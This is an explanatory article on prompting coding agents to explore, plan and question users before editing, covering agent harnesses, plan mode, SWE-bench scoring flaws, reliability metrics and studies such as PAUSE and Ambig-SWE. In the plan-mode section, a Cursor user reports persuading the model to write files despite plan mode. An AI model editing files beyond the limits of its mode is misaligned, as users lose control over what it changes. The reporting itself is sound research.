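# Prompting Coding Agents to Reason Before Acting: Decomposition, Exploration and Self-Critique

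## What a coding agent does and what reasoning before acting means

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by repeatedly choosing an action, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command, and then reading the result. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are widely used coding agents. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent may take dozens of actions before it reports back.

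Coding agents often go wrong early, when the model reads one file, settles on an explanation of the bug and makes an edit. Everything it does next depends on that explanation. "Reasoning before acting" loosely describes prompts and workflows that try to prevent this by making the model explore the code, plan, compare options or look for faults before it changes anything. Some of these workflows only add more thinking. Others also add a test run, a stronger model or a person's answer, which may explain most of any improvement.

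### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex works from the inside. The sequence is roughly this:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, notes on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and generates output. This usually includes some reasoning, followed by either a tool call (for example, a request to print a file) or a final message.
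3. If the output is a tool call, the software runs it.
4. The software appends the reasoning, the call and the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool.

The software in steps 1, 3 and 4 is the harness. It supplies the model's instructions and tools and runs its actions. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from 2026, stresses that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs a tool. The harness can also have a large effect on results. The slides cite a test in which the software company LangChain kept the same model, changed only the harness, and raised the score on 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5. LangChain made several changes at once, though: a prompt to plan, build, verify and fix; a map of the environment; a detector for repeated commands;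 and a required check before the agent could finish. According to the slides, the rule that the agent run its checks instead of rereading its own code contributed most, so the 13.7-point gain should not be credited to planning.

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Bolin points out that it includes both the model's input and its output, so the model's reasoning shares space with the files it has read. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request and run out of room. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length, and details from early in the work may be lost.

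A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results on one task. It shows whether the agent looked at the code before editing it, which the finished patch (the set of code changes the agent submits) does not. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, observes that researchers increasingly analyse trajectories as well as final outcomes.

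Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. The resolution rate is the share of benchmark tasks on which the agent's final change passes the hidden tests. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tracks this rate across 35 successive releases of one harness with the model held fixed, which separates the effect of the harness from the effect of the model.

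### An invented example: the rounding bug

In an invented example, an online shop receives a bug report that the checkout page rounds discounts wrongly. A 15% discount on a $4.70 item comes to 70.5 cents, which the shop's rule rounds to 71, but the page shows 70. The fault is in a shared function that the page calls to do the rounding, which drops any fraction of a cent. The invoice code calls the same function. Years ago somebody noticed that invoices were coming out low and made the invoice code add half a cent to each amount before the call, so invoices have been right ever since.

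The agent can easily make one of two mistakes. It can patch only the checkout page, which fixes the symptom but leaves a faulty function for the next page that calls it. Or it can correct the shared function without checking what else depends on it, which breaks invoices. The old workaround adds half a cent to a tax line of 70.1 cents, and the corrected function then rounds 70.6 up to 71 when the customer owes 70. A sound fix corrects the function and removes the workaround.

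### Four techniques, and three ways to get them

- Holding back the first edit means that the agent reads, searches and perhaps asks questions before it changes any file. In the rounding case it would search for every caller of the shared function first.
- Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller steps that the agent can do and check one at a time: reproduce the wrong discount, correct the function, remove the workaround, run the invoice tests.
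- Exploration can mean gathering information about the code, such as opening the invoice module. It can also mean generating different candidate solutions, such as a patch to the page and a patch to the function. An agent can do a great deal of one and none of the other.
- Self-critique is a model's review of its own plan or code, made in order to find faults. Here the useful question would be which other code the new function breaks.

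These overlap in practice. Writing a plan delays the first edit, for instance, and a good plan often starts with a search. They are still worth distinguishing, because an agent can wait without planning, or plan carefully after considering only one solution.

They also differ in how much outside evidence they bring in, meaning information the model did not produce by reasoning alone, such as a test result, a compiler error or a person's answer. Running the invoice tests gives the model new evidence, while rereading and rethinking its own patch does not. Delaying the first edit is a mixed case because the agent normally spends the delay reading code, so any benefit could come from the reading rather than the delay.

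A developer can get each of these behaviours through a prompt, a rule in the harness or training. A prompt takes the least effort, since one line can tell the agent to list every caller before it edits, but the model may ignore it. A harness rule is stricter because the software can block an edit until a plan exists or a test has run. Plan mode, in which the agent may read and propose but should not change files until a person approves, can be enforced by such a rule or rely only on an instruction. A harness can also offer a behaviour without enforcing it. For example, Codex has a built-in tool for updating a plan, but it has no effect unless the model calls it. With training, the model's developer rewards the behaviour until it appears unprompted, and the reasoning-effort setting then lets a user ask for more or less of it.

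The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. If a planning prompt produces no gain, planning may not help, the model may have ignored the prompt, or it may already plan without being prompted, in which case the comparison run included planning too. Researchers can tell which of these happened only by reading the trajectories.

### Where the techniques come from

Most of these ideas predate today's coding agents. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples in the prompt, with intermediate steps before each answer, so that the model would write such steps for new problems. The model still reasoned without acting on an environment or observing it. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let the model alternate between thoughts and actions and read an observation after each action. The agent chooses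 each move from A ∪ L, where A is the set of available actions and L is the space of language. A move from L, a thought, adds to the context the model uses to choose its next move, but it doesn't change the environment or return an observation. Codex uses the same kind of loop.

Four more papers followed in 2023. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the phrase "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to devise a plan of subtasks and then carry it out. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had the model propose and rate several possible next steps, while a search procedure looked ahead and, when a branch failed, returned to an earlier one. *Self-Refine* (2023) had one model draft an answer, write feedback on it and revise it in a repeating cycle, which uses three prompts and no training and can run without outside feedback. *Reflexion* (2023)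 instead relied on feedback from the environment, such as success or failure, which the agent turned into a written reflection and kept for its next attempt.

### Three meanings of reliability

A claim that a technique makes an agent more reliable may mean that the agent succeeds more often on one attempt, gives the same result on repeated attempts, or does less damage to code that already works. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability more broadly into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and also argues for measuring these separately from average success.

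Researchers usually report an agent's success rate on one attempt, called pass@1, but measuring consistency requires repeated runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates pass@1 from pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent solves a given task with probability p and its attempts are independent, its pass^k is p^k. Suppose two agents both score 80% on one attempt. One always solves the same 80% of tasks, so its pass^8 is 80%. The other has an 80% chance of solving each task, so its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%. A different metric, pass@k, also called coverage, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it tends to rise as k grows, while pass^k tends to fall.

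Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time on every task. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so consistency means little without the success rate.

Results can vary more between runs than they do because of a technique. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose the causes of software failures, Codex with a weaker model called Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes at the same medium reasoning effort. A planning prompt that appeared to add five points in a single run with Luna might have added nothing. The stronger model, Sol, was much steadier. The share of cases that the tested methods solved on some passes but not all was 7–8% with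 Sol, compared with 32–36% with Luna.

Damage to working code is the part that headline scores hide. Programmers call it a regression when a test that used to pass now fails. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 successive requests each, drawn from 140 Python projects, and made eight attempts at every chain. Three of the models look almost identical on one attempt and quite different otherwise:

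| Model | Success on one attempt | At least one success in eight | Attempts that broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 72.1% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3% | 60.7% | 37.8% |

GPT-6.1-sol is the most consistent of the three, since it tends to complete the same chains every time. GLM-5.3-Flash varies the most between attempts and breaks passing tests the least. Across all ten agents, between 23% and 43% of attempts broke a passing test, including attempts where the agent later repaired it.

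A higher success rate does not guarantee less damage to existing code. *TensorBench* (2026) compared three successive versions of Codex. The pass rate rose with each version, but the share of patches that broke an existing test rose from 28.1% to 36.7% and then fell to 23.6%. A change of prompt can also increase damage without changing the success rate. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) ran a small model on 100 bug reports, once with a plain prompt and once with instructions to write tests first. It fixed 31% of the bugs with either prompt, counting a bug as fixed even if the patch broke something else. But with the test-first instructions, the share of previously passing tests that its patches broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94%.

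### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

Many experiments on coding agents use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests. After it submits a patch, the grader runs one set of tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and a set of regression tests that passed before and should still pass. The patch counts as a success only if every test passes, so an agent that never found the bug gets the same zero as one that fixed it but broke something else. Alonso and colleagues note that leaderboards do not show the results of the regression tests.

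A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, because tests cover only the cases their writers thought to check. In the rounding example, the symptom-only patch would pass a hidden test that checks only the discount on the checkout page. The careless change to the shared function would also pass if the only invoice test used a tax line of 70.5 cents, because the broken code happens to get that amount right.

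Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a real case much like this. To fix a bug in the web framework Django, agents had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues produced stricter tests for about half of the 500 tasks and reran 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78%, and the leading agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. Language models generated the stricter tests, so some of those rejections may be mistakes. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the official fix, though different behaviour is not always wrong.

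Human reviewers are stricter still. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had actually merged. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They objected to some patches because of style, and to others because they broke other code or did not fix the bug. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after comments.

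The tests also reject some correct fixes. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up at least 16% of the benchmark, since the engineers did not examine the other 362 tasks. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed, which now looks too low.

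Contamination is a separate problem, because the bug reports and their fixes are public and may have been in a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce official fixes or task descriptions, in some cases word for word. If a model has already memorized the fix, planning cannot improve on it, and a useful technique will look useless. Contamination can also make a technique look better than it is. In one case GPT-5.2 recalled, while reasoning, a parameter called `edit_only` from a later Django release, which the tests required but the bug report did not explicitly specify. More reasoning gives a model more chances to recall such details, and the resulting gain would look like the result of better reasoning. Comparing the same model with and without a technique controls for many of the benchmark's faults, but it does not control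 for contamination.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, some because their tests let incomplete fixes pass.

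## Holding back the first edit: reading the code and asking questions

The argument for making an agent wait before it edits has three premises:

- Early edits anchor later reasoning. Once the agent in the rounding example has patched the checkout page, it may treat every later test failure as a fault in that patch, when the real fault is in the shared function.
- Reading changes the choice of edit. An agent that opens the invoice module finds the old workaround and knows to remove it.
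- Reversing an edit costs more than revising an intention. Changing "patch the page" to "patch the function" takes one sentence in a plan. A finished patch may come with new tests, changes in other files and a colleague who has already reviewed it.

All three are plausible but hard to test, because the agent usually also gets new information during the delay, such as a stronger model's advice or an answer from the user.

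### How plan mode works

Most developers encounter this delay through plan mode. In Claude Code, a user switches it on with a keystroke or by starting a request with `/plan`. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent then reads files, runs shell commands to explore, and writes a plan, while the harness blocks edits to the source code. When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and let the agent work with few interruptions, approve it but review each edit, or ask the agent to keep planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor.

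Shell commands need their own rule because they can also change files. If Claude Code's auto mode is available, a second model reviews commands during planning and can block them. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user before running any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands.

The one large exception to these protections is when a user starts Claude Code with "bypass permissions" available, a setting that lets the agent act without asking. The harness then does not block edits during planning, and neither the second model nor the user checks most commands, so whether the agent holds back depends almost entirely on its instructions.

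The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined those instructions in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* and found that the file-editing tools were still present in plan mode, and that the agent apparently used one of them to write the plan itself. Plan mode mostly added text: a notice that the agent must not edit anything except the plan, repeated reminders, and a suggested workflow. The workflow was to understand the request by reading code and asking questions, design an approach, check it against what the user wanted, and write a final plan. Ronacher concluded that a user could get similar behaviour by pasting in a similar prompt, though without the approval screen. The finding may not hold for an ordinary session today, because Ronacher normally gives the agent every permission, which is the exception that Anthropic's documentation describes, and because the software has changed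 since December 2025.

Telling an agent not to edit yet may not stop it. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt, a user of the code editor Cursor, reported persuading the model to write files in plan mode and asked for the software to remove write access instead. According to a forum reply, Cursor's plan mode now edits only Markdown files, the plain-text format agents usually use for plans. A rule like this guarantees that code edits are delayed, but the agent can still read the wrong files in the meantime.

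Anthropic's general guide to Claude Code places plan mode in a sequence of four steps:

1. Explore. In plan mode, the agent reads files and answers questions.
2. Plan. The agent writes a detailed implementation plan, which the user can edit.
3. Implement. The user approves the plan, and the agent writes the code and checks it against the plan.
4. Commit. The agent records the change with a descriptive message and opens a request to merge it.

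Anthropic recommends this sequence because an agent that starts coding straight away may solve the wrong problem. In the guide, Anthropic also warns that planning adds overhead, and advises users to skip it for small, clear jobs such as fixing a typo, adding a log line or renaming a variable. As a rule of thumb, it suggests skipping the plan if you could describe the change in one sentence. It says planning helps most when the user is unsure of the approach, the change affects several files, or the code is unfamiliar. OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex similarly recommends planning first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe.

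Anthropic's course lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* goes further and teaches engineers to begin their sessions in plan mode. The lesson assumes they already have an approved feature design, so it doesn't really conflict with the advice about typos.

The one-sentence rule fails in the rounding example, though. "Make the shared function round half a cent up" is one sentence, but the change breaks the invoices. A user would realise the task needed a plan only if they already knew about the workaround.

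### PAUSE: a stronger model's plan before the first edit

The advice above comes from experience. Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *PAUSE*, interrupting agents just before their first edit and giving them a plan.

They first measured when agents edit. Of 500 recorded runs of Qwen3-coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified, 476 included an edit to the project's source code, not counting scratch files and scripts that the agent wrote to reproduce the bug. The median first source edit came 60% of the way through the run's actions, and 80.5% of these runs had their first edit after the midpoint. Before it, the agent mostly ran commands and read files. The typical run therefore did not begin with a hasty edit, but the long investigation was often not enough. Qwen3-coder solved only 228 of the 500 tasks in the recorded runs that Patel and colleagues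 later tried to rescue.

PAUSE works as follows:

1. The harness checks each action before running it. Patel and colleagues define the first source edit as k* = min{t : q(a_t)}, where a_t is the agent's action at step t, and q(a) is true if a is a file-editor request aimed at one of the project's source files. The check needs no extra call to a model.
2. The harness blocks that edit.
3. A second model, the planner, reads the bug report and the record of the run so far. It doesn't see the blocked edit or the reasoning attached to it, and it has no tools, so it can't open any files itself.
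4. The planner writes one plan, which names the likely cause, the code to change, and the repair with its rationale.
5. The harness adds the plan to the agent's conversation as a message from the user. The agent continues with its history and files intact, and is free to follow the plan or to propose the same edit again.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and SWE-agent as the harness, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved rose from 50.2% (251 tasks) to 65.0% (325 tasks). On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, the share rose from 28.3% to 43.0%. The planner cost about $26 for all 500 Verified tasks, and Qwen3-coder used 5.3% fewer tokens.

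The gain varied with the harness. In OpenHands the resolution rate rose from 45.4% to 62.2%, but in a third harness, Pi, it rose only from 37.0% to 43.0%. One likely reason is that in Pi, Qwen3-coder sometimes changed source files through shell commands, which the trigger does not detect. In OpenHands the agent solved 106 new tasks with a plan but failed 22 that it had solved without one. On the Rust tasks in the multilingual set, it solved 16 with a plan and 19 without.

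In these results, the agents both paused and received advice from a much stronger model. To separate the two effects, Patel and colleagues took 223 failed Qwen3-coder runs and restored each one to its last explicit reasoning step before the first source edit. They let the agent continue from there under different conditions, always with the same history, files and remaining budget. They did the same with 174 failed runs of Devstral-small, another small open model.

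| What the agent received before continuing | Qwen3-coder runs recovered | Devstral-small runs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| A message telling it to reconsider | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| A plan from its own model | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% | 30.5% |

For Qwen3-coder, the first three rows represent 9, 13 and 12 runs out of 223, which are too close to distinguish, while the last represents 79. When the agent's own model wrote the plan, the technique lacked only the stronger adviser. It still included the interruption, the fresh look at the evidence and a written plan, but did about as well as no intervention. The message to reconsider did no better, even though it identified a specific reasoning step as a possible cause of failure. Patel and colleagues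 suggest that an agent told its reasoning may be flawed still has to find a replacement, which a good plan would supply.

The first row is low partly because every run in the table had already failed once. The agents ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so an agent that continues from the same point will often fail again. The table therefore can't show that pausing never helps. But the selection of failed runs doesn't explain the gap between the agent's own plan and GPT-5.6 Sol's, because both conditions started from the same runs.

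In a live comparison with two other methods, the same adviser also helped a great deal whichever rule decided when it gave advice. LivePlan calls an adviser when fixed rules detect trouble, such as an agent repeating itself, and the SICA overseer reviews the run on a schedule. With GPT-5.6 Sol as adviser in all three methods, LivePlan reached 61.8% on Verified, PAUSE 65.0% and SICA 67.6%, compared with 50.2% for the agent alone. Neither LivePlan nor SICA differed significantly from PAUSE, though SICA's advice cost about nine times as much as PAUSE's.

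Patel and colleagues also tested the timing directly, by restoring failed runs at different points and asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a new plan at each. On the 161 tasks that they could grade at every point, the results were:

| Where the run stopped for a plan | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the actions | 26.7% |
| At the last reasoning step before the first source edit (PAUSE) | 34.8% |
| Immediately before the first source edit | 31.1% |
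| After 90% of the actions | 31.1% |

None of the alternatives differed significantly from PAUSE. The 20% cut came closest to significance, with p = 0.12 on a larger set of 207 tasks. In a smaller test, 15 of 29 runs recovered with or without waiting for a later source edit. Moving the plan changed recovery by about eight percentage points at most, while changing who wrote it changed recovery by 30 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the content of the advice.

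Bad plans can also do harm. When a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, wrote the plans for all the runs, the score across the full 500 tasks fell from 45.6% to 43.4%. Its plans fixed some failed runs but derailed others that had been going well. Of 178 tasks that Qwen3-coder had originally solved, 26 failed after a plan from the weaker model, compared with 10 after a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten also failed when the agent resumed without a plan, so the stronger model's plans caused no more failures than resuming alone.

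SHERLOC, an earlier method, is closer to the usual advice to read first. It runs a separate investigation to locate the fault, then passes the findings to the agent. With a weak model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, as the investigator, SHERLOC scored 42.2%. This was also below the unaided agent, even though the investigator used more than four times as many tokens as the same model used to write PAUSE plans.

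Both agents were small open models, so GPT-5.6 Sol could help them a lot. A leading model might gain much less from an adviser about as capable as itself. Patel and colleagues checked that nothing leaked during the runs, but they could not rule out contamination, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen some of the official fixes in training.

### Testing the three premises

On the 167 tasks available for this comparison, a plan that arrived after 90% of the actions recovered 32.3% of the tasks, and the earlier plan recovered 34.7%. If early edits strongly anchored the agent, the late plan should have failed much more often, because by then the agent had built on its own changes. A sample this small could miss a moderate effect, but the result gives little support to a strong one.

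Earlier reasoning did not seem to hold the agent back much either. Patel and colleagues gave the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans to fresh agents with a full budget and none of the failed run's history. These agents recovered 81 of the 223 failures, compared with 79 for agents that kept the history. Both results concern agents that received a good plan from outside. Without one, agents mostly stayed stuck, and the experiment can't show whether they had become attached to a bad idea or couldn't think of a better one. To guard against such attachment, Anthropic's guide recommends starting a new session after two failed corrections, because the old one is full of failed approaches.

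The premise about reading has somewhat better support. Recovery was lowest when the planner saw only the first fifth of the run, though this difference could be due to chance. The planner also seems to have needed the evidence rather than the agent's thoughts about it. When Patel and colleagues removed the agent's explicit reasoning steps from the planner's input in OpenHands, the agent solved 318 tasks instead of 311, which is not a significant change.

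But after reading the code, an agent often knows where to edit without knowing what to write. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares agents' trajectories with a checklist of things they should establish before coding. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 54.2% of the points about code structure. Codex covered 42.0% of the points about code structure and 41.9% of the points about what the data mean. The agents did best on the intent and scope of the request, and were weaker on how to implement and verify the change.

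How hard an edit is to reverse depends on what the agent changed and who has to deal with it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can return both the code and the conversation to an earlier point. Anthropic's guide suggests letting the agent try something risky and rewinding if it fails, instead of planning every move. But the saved copies cover only changes made with the file-editing tools, so rewinding won't restore a database column that the agent deleted by running a command. People's time is also harder to recover. According to Anthropic's course lesson, rework is already slow when a reviewer first sees a change as a finished patch. The premise that edits are hard to reverse is therefore weak for an agent working alone on files it can restore, and much stronger when its actions affect other systems or people.

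### Asking the user

Some facts aren't in the code. In the rounding example, the agent can find the invoice workaround by reading, but unless somebody wrote the decision down, it has to ask whether the shop wants to refund customers whom the page has already charged wrongly. Asking the user therefore works differently from reading or waiting, and experiments should measure its effect separately.

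*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of asking questions by removing information from bug reports. GPT-4o shortened the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified into summaries that left out the crucial details. Six models then worked in three settings: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user with the full report in hand, and replied that it didn't have the information when the report contained no answer.

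When the prompt required them to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more tasks than they did from the summary alone, with a relative gain of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

These gains are probably larger than a developer would see. The summaries were meant to be too vague to solve, and most real reports are clearer. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which an agent can find out by reading the code. Claude Sonnet 4 got file locations from the user on 12% of tasks, and two weaker models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama, did so on about 30%. Part of the benefit, especially for the weaker models, therefore came from being told which files to change.

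The models rarely asked questions unless they were required to. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model a mix of full reports and summaries, with one of three prompts. The mildest prompt told the model to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that success depended on having every detail. An ideal agent would ask about all the summaries and none of the full reports, while one that guessed whether to ask would be right half the time.

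- Claude Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time with the mildest prompt and 89% with the strongest.
- Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the middle prompt, at 84%. With the strongest it fell to 76%, because it asked about 36% of the reports that were already complete.
- Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt.
- With the two stronger prompts, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything.

So a line such as "ask me questions if anything is unclear" can work well, do nothing, or produce many needless questions, depending on the model. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at judging when to ask.

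Reading the code first seems to improve the questions. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked only about what they could not find there, averaging about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask questions, began asking immediately and needed about six to get a similar amount of information.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a follow-up study, kept the coding agent fixed and changed only which model asked the questions. The open model Seed OSS 36B did the coding on 250 reports with details removed. A separate model asked questions before the work began, and the answers came from the original report.

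| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | – |

The best questions closed three quarters of the performance gap between working from the incomplete report and working from the full one. CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asks the user fewer questions.

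A question's usefulness depended partly on its subject. Error messages and stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to a crash) had the strongest association with success, although the uncertainty ranges for the different kinds of information overlapped. Errors were the subject of 26% of CLARITI's questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

The other part was whether a user could answer the questions. Most people can copy a stack trace into a message, but few could say in what order a web framework's internal layers run. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a version of CLARITI without a reward for answerable questions, it asked 2.5 questions per task and the agent solved 24.4% of tasks, barely more than with no questions. They attribute this to useless exchanges cluttering the agent's context. Real users would also be less helpful than a simulated user with the full report, because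 they may forget or misremember details.

An agent can learn what the user wants and still fail to build it. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), agents build whole projects from vague requirements and can question a simulated user. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall. The best overall score was 38.2%.

Most public benchmarks give no credit for asking questions. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed the coding results that six large developers published with their models in the year to October 2026. Of the 26 public benchmarks they used, 24 specify the required behaviour in advance, so a model can get the top score on all 24 without detecting that a request is incomplete. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tries to measure this skill with 100 tasks based on incomplete client requirements, and scores an agent's questions separately from its software.

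Claude Code and Codex each have a plan mode in which the agent can ask the user questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest having the agent interview the user about a large or vague feature before it writes any code. Anthropic also recommends turning the answers into a written specification and starting a new session to implement it. Ronacher does something similar without plan mode. The agent writes its questions, Ronacher answers them in a text editor, and they repeat this until the document looks right.

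On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code normally starts in auto mode, which encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Users who want questions can still get them by explicitly asking for them in the prompt.

### The cost of reading widely

Reading files uses up the context window, whether or not the files are relevant. According to Anthropic's guide, a single debugging session or exploration can use tens of thousands of tokens. The guide also warns that performance declines as the window fills, and that the model sometimes loses track of earlier instructions.

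The guide's main remedy is to use subagents, which are separate instances of the model that read in their own context windows and return a summary. This leaves more room in the main context window, but the agent that makes the edit depends on what the summary includes. In the rounding example, a subagent might report that the invoice code calls the shared function but omit that the invoice code adds half a cent first.

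Another remedy is to write the summary in advance. Many projects contain an instruction file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The file typically describes how the project is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. If such files replaced some of the reading, agents would find the right code sooner.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that they didn't. The researchers tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 older SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked with no file, with a file generated by a language model or, on the new tasks, with the developers' own file.

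Generated files lowered the average resolution rate by 0.5% on the older tasks and 2% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a run by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents did act on the instruction files. They used uv, a Python packaging tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With an instruction file present, they also searched more, read more files and ran more tests, and GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens. But they took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as they did without an instruction file. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more, partly because it kept searching for and rereading an instruction file that was already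 in its context.

This result is also indirect evidence about delaying the first edit. The files made agents explore and test more, both of which a longer wait should encourage, but success did not measurably improve. The files changed other things too, but extra reading evidently isn't valuable in itself.

Khatri (2026) offers a reason in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*. Codex attempted 17 tasks from three projects, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them, with no instruction file, with the file in every prompt, or with a set of reference pages to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs under these conditions, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. Khatri then examined the near misses and found that the agents mostly had the facts they needed. One task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a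 failure, a poor design choice rather than a gap in its knowledge of the project. The study is small, and Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, but its results agree with those of the larger study.

Studies disagree about whether AGENTS.md files save time and tokens. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that a file cut the average run from 163 seconds to 130 and reduced output tokens by about 20%, but Gloaguen and colleagues found the reverse.

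The content of the file may account for some of the disagreement. One of the projects Khatri tested has a test suite that takes more than 20 minutes to run, and its instruction file includes a warning about this. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt was nearly a quarter shorter. The result comes from only five tasks, and the file saved no time in a project with fast tests. Still, a slow test suite is the kind of thing an agent can otherwise discover only by waiting for it to run. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend leaving out the overview of the code and including only instructions that the agent needs and that the project's other documentation doesn't already give.

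## Breaking a task into a written plan

An instruction file covers a whole project, while a plan covers one task. People use the word "plan" for at least four different things. In the rounding example they would look like this:

- An ordered list of steps. Reproduce the wrong discount, find every caller of the shared function, correct the function, remove the half-cent workaround from the invoice code, then run the checkout and invoice tests.
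- A design decision. The shared function will do all the rounding, and its callers will pass it exact amounts. This rules out a patch to the checkout page but leaves the order of work open.
- A specification of behaviour. An amount of 70.5 cents becomes 71, an amount of 70.1 becomes 70, and no invoice total changes. It mentions no file or function, so very different programs could satisfy it.
- A division of work among agents. One agent corrects the function while another removes the workaround. Neither change is safe alone. Correcting only the function breaks the invoices, and removing only the workaround makes a tax line of 70.5 cents come out as 70.

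An agent can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, an agent that has decided to patch the checkout page can follow a clear list of steps without a mistake and still leave the shared function broken.

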